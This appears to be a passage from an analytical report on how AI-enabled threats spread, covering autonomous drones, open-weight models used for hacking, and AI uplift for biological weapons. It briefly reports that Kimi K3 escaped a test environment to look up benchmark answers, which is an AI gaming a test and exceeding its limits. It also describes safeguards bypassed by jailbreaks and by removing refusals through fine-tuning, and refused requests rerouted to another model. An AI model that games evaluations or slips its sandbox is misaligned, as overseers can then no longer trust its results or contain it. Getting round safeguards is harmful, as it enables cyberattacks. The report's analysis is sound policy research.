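If the arms-race explanation is right, states should develop the capability first and it should then leak to armed groups. States did come first. Russia was using image recognition in 2023 and both armies used it widely by 2025, while the armed groups still relied on pilots. The capability has not yet leaked, but technology from this war can spread quickly. Russian fibre-optic drones began causing Ukraine serious trouble in mid-2024, and the FLA, which had Ukrainian trainers, was flying its own by July 2025.

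The proliferation explanation predicts that non-state groups will use commercial parts to build drones that find their own targets at about the same time as states do. The evidence supports this prediction less well. The American manufacturer Skydio developed object tracking for consumer drones in 2014, and customers used it to film athletes. Three years later, Islamic State was bombing Mosul with hobby drones, but it still used human pilots. The best evidence for the prediction is the Molniya, which civilians designed from commercial parts before the state paid to expand production. But they were working for an army at war, whose soldiers tested each version.

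Armed groups may have had little need for the technology. Russia and Ukraine adopted terminal guidance because jamming made piloted drones unreliable, but a group whose enemy has few jammers can keep piloting its drones by radio. If so, demand will rise as more governments buy jammers to protect their troops from insurgents. The technology would then spread because of competition between governments and rebels, even without rivalry between states.

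Brookings' *Cascading chaos* says non-state actors can get battlefield AI through commercial products or through exports of technology that states have developed. Iran could become a source of such exports. Russia makes its own versions of Iran's Shahed drone and has given some of them computer-vision targeting. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made drones of this type against the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear whether those drones had AI targeting, but Iran sponsors the Houthis and has sent them Shaheds before. A Russian guidance computer in the wreckage of a Houthi drone would be strong evidence for the arms-race explanation. The evidence for proliferation would be just as strong if a group with no sponsor guided its drones with a hobbyist's computer running free software.

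### Russell's warning, four years later

Russell warned in 2022 that open-source AI and light processors made it possible to turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons, and that once somebody had adapted the software for killing, its spread around the world was "inevitable". The technical part of the warning has proved right, since Russia now makes such weapons with computers sold to students and hobbyists. The predicted spread to non-state actors has not visibly happened, although four years is a short time to test a claim that something will eventually happen.

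Russell thought that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would be much like small numbers of piloted ones, and that either might raise the deaths in an atrocity from tens to hundreds. He saw more danger in very large numbers of autonomous weapons, which a small group could use without having to find thousands of pilots. One FPV strike in Ukraine still takes three to six people, so removing the pilot would save a good deal of labour. But the groups in Mali lack drones more than they lack pilots, and better software would not give them more drones.

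This supports Russell's preferred remedy, which was to control the aircraft because nobody could control the code. Manufacturers would check their customers, limit where drones can fly and build in kill switches. Remotely piloted weapons would have no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, which would make them harder to convert to autonomous use. These measures would work better on finished drones from large companies than on FPV drones assembled from parts or guidance modules designed to fit almost any aircraft.

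AI guidance may help armed groups sooner by reducing the skill they need. Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Lyammouri and Milnes estimated that each FLA pilot in the attack at Gao needed nearly 480 hours of practice. The software could do much of the flying that takes so long to learn, though it could not plan an attack in two waves. A group with this software would need foreign trainers less, so a technology that two states developed against each other could make state sponsors less important.

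## Open-weight models and the rivalry between the United States and China

The attackers who used ARTEX mostly connected it to Chinese language models. Developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If they do this because of the US-China rivalry, much of what looks like ordinary proliferation began with that rivalry. If they would have done it anyway, the recent hacking cases support the proliferation explanation about as much as they appear to.

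### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer screen requests or close accounts. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse some requests, and anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing than the original training.

Developers can't take back the weights they release either. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Forkast points out that people can copy them and run them on machines with no outside connection. Li Puhua's withdrawal of ARTEX failed for much the same reason.

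Some open-weight models can be misused with little or no tampering. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but American and British government evaluators found something similar in Kimi K3. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking in their tests.

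### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on a general index of AI ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

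Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months when allowing for error in the scores, and six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

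Most of these scores come from public tests, which developers can train their models to pass. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Open models may therefore be further behind in real use than the usual figures suggest.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi had matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated company networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

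K3 can be downloaded, but most users have to rent computers to run it because its weights would fill the memory of more than 40 top gaming graphics cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on one such card, which costs under $2,500, lagged 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them on four measures, including exam questions and users' votes on which answer was better. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. The practical lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old.

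### Why companies publish their weights

A company can profit from giving away an expensive model. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro into its apps and its paid service for programmers on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. It also offers a version that runs two to three times faster, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Few customers own machines that can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so many will pay somebody to run it for them, and publishing the weights advertises the model to them.

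American companies also use Kimi. The coding company Cursor used it to help build its own programming agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives it some of its "lower-level work", as Fortune (2026) reported. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the competition among open developers as brutal, and reports very large savings for customers once an open model can do a task for which they previously paid to use a closed one.

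Research norms mattered more at the start. In July 2022, BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, a large model that anyone could download. Meta had released OPT-175B for non-commercial use two months earlier. Today's developers only partly follow the norms of open science. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so other scientists can use these models but cannot reproduce them. Companies may have legal reasons to keep their data private, but if science were the main motive, one would expect at least a few exceptions.

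The Chinese government has encouraged open release too. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to endorse open-source technology, and an August 2025 State Council plan for spreading AI through the economy supports open-source AI. These endorsements are much weaker evidence than an order to publish a particular model would be. Still, the government could presumably have stopped these companies from publishing, so it at least consented to their releases.

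The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more openly strategic, encouraging American open models partly because they could become global standards and so gain strategic value. This is fairly good evidence of motive, because the government itself tied its support for open models to international influence. But the plan left developers to decide whether to release open models, and OpenAI published its gpt-oss models less than two weeks later, too soon for the plan to have prompted them.

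Epoch AI's list of models shows that leading companies in both countries did not keep publishing their best models, which suggests that government encouragement was not decisive. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, on its own servers. Meta published its Llama models for years, then offered Muse Spark only through its own service in April 2026. By October, Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, was listing Muse among the open-weight families, so Meta seems to have changed course again. Commercial interests explain these reversals better than national policy does, since a company has less reason to give away a model that customers will pay for.

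### Whether chip controls helped or hindered

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. These restrictions could have reduced open release, because companies with fewer chips may train worse models. They could also have encouraged it, because a company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish the weights and let customers find the hardware to run the model.

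Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026, "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," and added that this forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. The statement supports the idea that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient, but does not explain why they publish.

Epoch AI's figures are consistent with Zhang's account. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If the methods that saved computation in training also make a model cheaper to run, the controls may have made Chinese models more useful to small groups, including criminal ones.

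The controls did not stop Chinese open models from improving. On a combined score by SemiAnalysis, in which 100 is the best result of each period, Meta's Llama 2 had scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, more than two years into the controls, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Open models might have caught up even sooner without the controls, but there is no way to test this.

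It is also unclear how effective the controls were. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A senior White House official separately alleged that Moonshot had covertly copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If this is true, some of K3's ability came from an American commercial product, and closed models are also a source of proliferation.

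Comparing companies gives a somewhat clearer answer. Meta, OpenAI and France's Mistral have all published weights without facing the chip controls, while Alibaba faces them and has withheld some of its strongest models. Chip scarcity is therefore neither necessary for open release nor enough to guarantee it. It may still have increased the number of releases, but the case for this rests mostly on the plausible argument that open release lets customers run the models on their own hardware.

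### The American response

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up the United States' own open models. Building up those American models would let anyone, including extortionists, download more capable models.

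Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo eleven days later and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon was using rivalry with China to promote an open release, as the arms-race explanation would predict. It also has a commercial motive, because it rents out computers that customers can use to run such models.

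Whatever Amazon's reasons for releasing it, Ergo probably adds little to the threat, because an attacker could already download a better model from China. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Rivalry may do more to discourage governments from restricting open models than to persuade companies to publish them. If the United States banned its companies from releasing weights, developers around the world would turn to Chinese models, and a Chinese ban would likewise send them to American ones. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Concern about China would explain that decision, but so would concern for the researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

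### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is a useful test of how much one company's choices matter, because Moonshot limited what it published. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

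Moonshot then tested whether versions of the model trained with and without the security material could use recently disclosed flaws to take control of programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
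| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material, unpublished | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3, and doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved four in five tasks, which makes it a very capable hacking tool and far better than the one Moonshot had published in July.

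Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from advancing the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cut put the model below DeepSeek's, whereas the uncut version would have been ahead. This limits the good the cut can have done, because an attacker who needed an open model to write exploits could use DeepSeek's.

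AISI's results suggest the cut was even less effective. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Breaking into a whole network takes a lot of general programming and planning skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

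Moonshot and Zhipu work in the same country, under the same industrial policy and the same American chip controls. Two months apart, one cut its model's hacking skills before release and the other released a model with safeguards that testers easily bypassed. The rivalry cannot explain that difference, because it was the same for both companies. It could still explain why both published their weights.

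Moonshot also had its own reasons to look careful. Constantin reports that K3 attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot sells to foreign businesses and has been accused of using banned chips, so another scandal would be especially damaging. Pressure from Washington may therefore have made the release slightly safer.

A cautious company can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. About four months later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly capable.

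### The case that open models help defenders

Moonshot argues that open models help people who protect software, such as teams checking old programs that rarely get a security review. It also thinks hacking ability should spread gradually, presumably so that defenders have time to adapt. AISI lists other benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of AI safety research. A hospital or ministry that cannot send its code to a foreign company could check that code with an open model on its own machines. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's lax safeguards but accept that its capabilities can benefit defenders.

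The restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that some of these benefits do not require open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic decided whom to trust with the model, and most of the world's programmers did not get access. The argument for open models is strongest in their case.

Finding a flaw also helps a defender only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. In an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to exploit that delay. The developers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes before the update reaches users, and an attacker can use a fix to locate the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The same model might have helped the developers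 find those flaws, so which side benefits more depends on which acts faster. Large software companies can probably keep up, but the gangs in the ARTEX cases do better against organisations that take months to update.

### Would open models exist without the rivalry?

The first large open models came before most of the policies that now seem to encourage them. The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI and Lambert.

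| Date | Weights released | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Meta's OPT-175B | |
| July 2022 | BigScience's BLOOM | |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu | |
| October 2022 | | American controls on chip exports to China |
| February 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 | American AI Action Plan |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Chinese plan for spreading AI through the economy |

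Neither the chip controls nor the Action Plan can have started open release, because a Chinese developer was already sharing the weights of GLM-130B with researchers two months before the controls. This favours the proliferation explanation.

The timing does not rule out rivalry altogether. China announced in 2017, well before any of these models came out, that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The reasons for sharing models may also have changed. Researchers shared the first ones, but companies release most of today's, which cost much more to train.

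The gap between Chinese and American open models gives a rough idea of how much the rivalry could help attackers. If Chinese companies publish models only because of the rivalry, then without it the best open model on 3 December would have been Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo matches the closed models of 177 days earlier and Kimi matches those of 93 days earlier, so attackers would have been using technology about 84 days older.

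That estimate is too high if Chinese companies would have published some models anyway, as GLM-130B suggests. It is too low if Amazon released Ergo only because of Chinese competition, since without Ergo the best remaining open model would be weaker. The estimate also depends on the date. Ergo had been available for just two days, and removing the Chinese models in November would have set attackers back further.

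On this evidence, the rivalry does little to explain why open-weight models exist, but it may explain why the best ones are so good. Without it, developers would probably still have released open models to win customers, build their reputations and follow research custom, though perhaps fewer and later. An attacker with a long list of poorly protected targets could have made do with the older models.

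The lags between open and closed models can't show whether the rivalry has sped up AI as a whole. If competition between the United States and China brought every open and closed model forward by a year, the lags would stay the same, but criminals would get each capability a year sooner.

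## Biological weapons: state programmes and AI help for novices

Hacking and armed drones already have victims, but no biological attack that depended on AI appears to have happened. The fear that AI will help a small group make a biological weapon therefore rests mostly on forecasts. The available evidence comes from a few historical programmes, some experiments with volunteers, and AI companies' judgements of their own models.

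### What the Soviet Union managed and Aum Shinrikyo did not

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, most of it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials believed they were in an arms race because they suspected that the United States was still making biological weapons, but it had stopped after President Nixon renounced them in 1969.

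The cult Aum Shinrikyo was rich for a non-state group, with assets estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It had thousands of followers, including some with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it is not known to have killed anyone with either. The anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

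The Soviet programme's far larger budget is probably only part of the explanation. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers took several years to get anthrax production working at a new plant in Kazakhstan, even with written instructions and experienced staff from an older site. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge and to how well an organisation lets its scientists share it.

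Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds: knowledge that could be written down but rarely is, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team whose members each know a part. Aum's scientists worked in secret for a leader who wanted quick results, which are poor conditions for building up the third kind.

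Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people overrate the skill barrier. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

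If they are right, AI may matter less than people fear. A great many people already have basic laboratory skills, yet biological attacks are very rare, so few people seem to want to commit one. Teaching novices would then add only slightly to the number of people both willing and able to attack. It would add more if most people who want to commit mass murder are untrained, but a group with that aim can also recruit scientists, as Aum did.

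### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can replace training comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

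Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff taught participants only about safety. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

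With only nine successes, the trial's estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from AI users finishing at about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, overestimating both how much AI would help and how well novices would do without it.

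The secondary results favour AI. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% kept human cells growing, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is still possible.

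A real novice attacker would face some extra difficulties, because the trial's organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and broke the project into separate tasks. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and today's models are much better than those tested. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Bad advice was part of the reason for the low completion rates, which makes them weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they appear. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which is a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had also requested wrong items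 and then used those, so only 29 began the final bench work with a plan that could succeed. Of those 29, 12 finished the task.

The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 20% (12 of 60). The 29 may also have been the more able participants, which would make the bench work look easier than it is for most people. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit, but they have not yet shown that better advice helps more novices succeed.

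### Why written tests give such different results

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3.

AI also helps novices a great deal with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, is often cited as finding that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high.

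| What novices did | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept human cells growing (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Average score on a written virology test (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | 0.277 | 0.051 |

Experts write the questions in written tests, so the questions include the relevant facts and use the right terms. A novice in the laboratory has to ask their own questions, and may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. The models alone often scored higher on the written tests than novices using them, so novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability even without laboratory work.

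Laboratory work also produces ambiguous results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, warns that existing tests may miss this ambiguity because they use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

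Planning an attack falls somewhere between a written test and laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with limited training write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some used the model only to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found no material benefit from the model for biological weapons, only for radiological ones. Amazon says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further safety training.

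However, they counted an effect as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, which for a probability means ten percentage points. Of two expert panels, the one with the lower ratings gave the biological plans written with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the model had doubled that chance from 1.3%, which would matter a great deal, the rise would have fallen far short of the threshold. The finding is therefore good evidence that the model had no large effect, but it does little to rule out a small one.

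### What the companies say about their strongest models

Anthropic sorts models by two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at the first level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A model at the second, CB-2, could help with new weapons by replacing or greatly speeding up expert researchers. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

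Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5 with less confidence, calling it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI has applied its stricter biological safeguards since July 2025, when it said it had no definitive evidence that the model in question could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. These classifications are partly precautions, so they do not contradict the laboratory trial.

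Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that some models outperformed PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting experiments. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written plans with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. Trained people may therefore gain more than novices, because they can recognise a bad answer. Aum's scientists would have been closer to trained biologists than to the trial's novices, so the lack of a large laboratory trial with experienced people is a serious gap.

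The judgements also depend heavily on companies testing their own models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a controlled trial of this kind for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and that trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people. The institute listed none for DeepSeek or Zhipu, whose open-weight models nobody can withdraw once released.

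### Design tools that anyone can download

Biological design tools are AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures. Scientists use them to design new proteins and other molecules, often for medicines. The tools suit people who can already evaluate and make these molecules, so they probably help experts more than novices.

The best-known warning comes from chemistry. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) recounts how researchers ran drug-discovery software in reverse and obtained designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. They did not make any of them. The article adds that quite a few scientists think existing safety measures are enough.

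Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only about 3% of several hundred biological AI models had any safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, a large open model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This weakens the model where it would be most dangerous, but its weights are public, so someone with enough skill could train it further on the missing genomes.

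Many companies that make DNA to order also screen their orders, which catches people whatever software they used. This screening may be getting weaker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a test of how to evade it.

### Whether attempts have increased

The proliferation explanation predicts more attempted biological attacks as more people gain access to AI. Access has widened, and MIT Technology Review notes that some users have asked Claude how to make dangerous pathogens. But asking falls far short of attempting an attack, and nobody has shown that AI has made biological attacks more common.

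Three years without a serious attempt count only slightly against the explanation, because such attempts were rare to begin with. If the world normally sees one every ten years and AI has doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years would fall from 74% to 55%.

The most detailed record of suspicious use involves scientists rather than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. Most of the cases had links to a state, such as government funding or a military institute. The users hid their location or went through resellers. When Claude refused requests, one reseller's platform sent them to another company's model. The platform's operator regained access within days of a ban.

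The researchers may have done nothing worse than break Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who pointed out that all the pathogens involved are existing public health problems. Koblentz thought hiding could be a sign of a weapons programme, or simply of scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

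If any of this work belonged to a weapons programme, a state would be getting help from a commercial product, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude. But this help would not create an asymmetric threat, because a government laboratory is not a weak actor.

### Secret programmes and hurried releases

The first of two arms-race explanations is that states build biological weapons in secret and their skills or materials then reach others. The Soviet programme shows that rivalry can produce such weapons. In recent years the US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny. Outsiders would find it hard to check these assessments, and Anthropic notes that most researchers at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet programme, believed their work was basic or defensive.

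There is less evidence of leaks from these programmes than of the programmes themselves. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge, so they funded civilian work for them. No terrorist group is publicly known to have acquired a working weapon from these scientists.

The closest case is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the training and the material both came from a government biodefence programme, and they let one insider do what Aum could not do with all its money. AI played no part, so the case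 points to the older kind of arms race as a driver of the threat.

In the second form, competition between countries hurries companies into releasing models before anyone has tested them properly. There is good evidence that companies are hurrying. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and by the time its results appeared six months later, the models it used were out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that rigorous long studies "don’t fit hectic commercial release schedules" and proposes a new trial every six months. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in Gounder's article that no American policy requires developers to assess such models for biological risks.

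There is much less evidence that rivalry between countries causes the hurry. American officials do cite China when they argue against burdening developers with rules, so rivalry may help explain the missing requirement. But companies would compete for customers even without China, and customers' demands also affect safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly so that people could get answers about health and schoolwork. That change looks like an attempt to make the product less irritating to use. An internal record showing that a developer cut short a biological test because a Chinese model was about to appear would be much stronger evidence for the arms-race explanation, but no such record has come to light.
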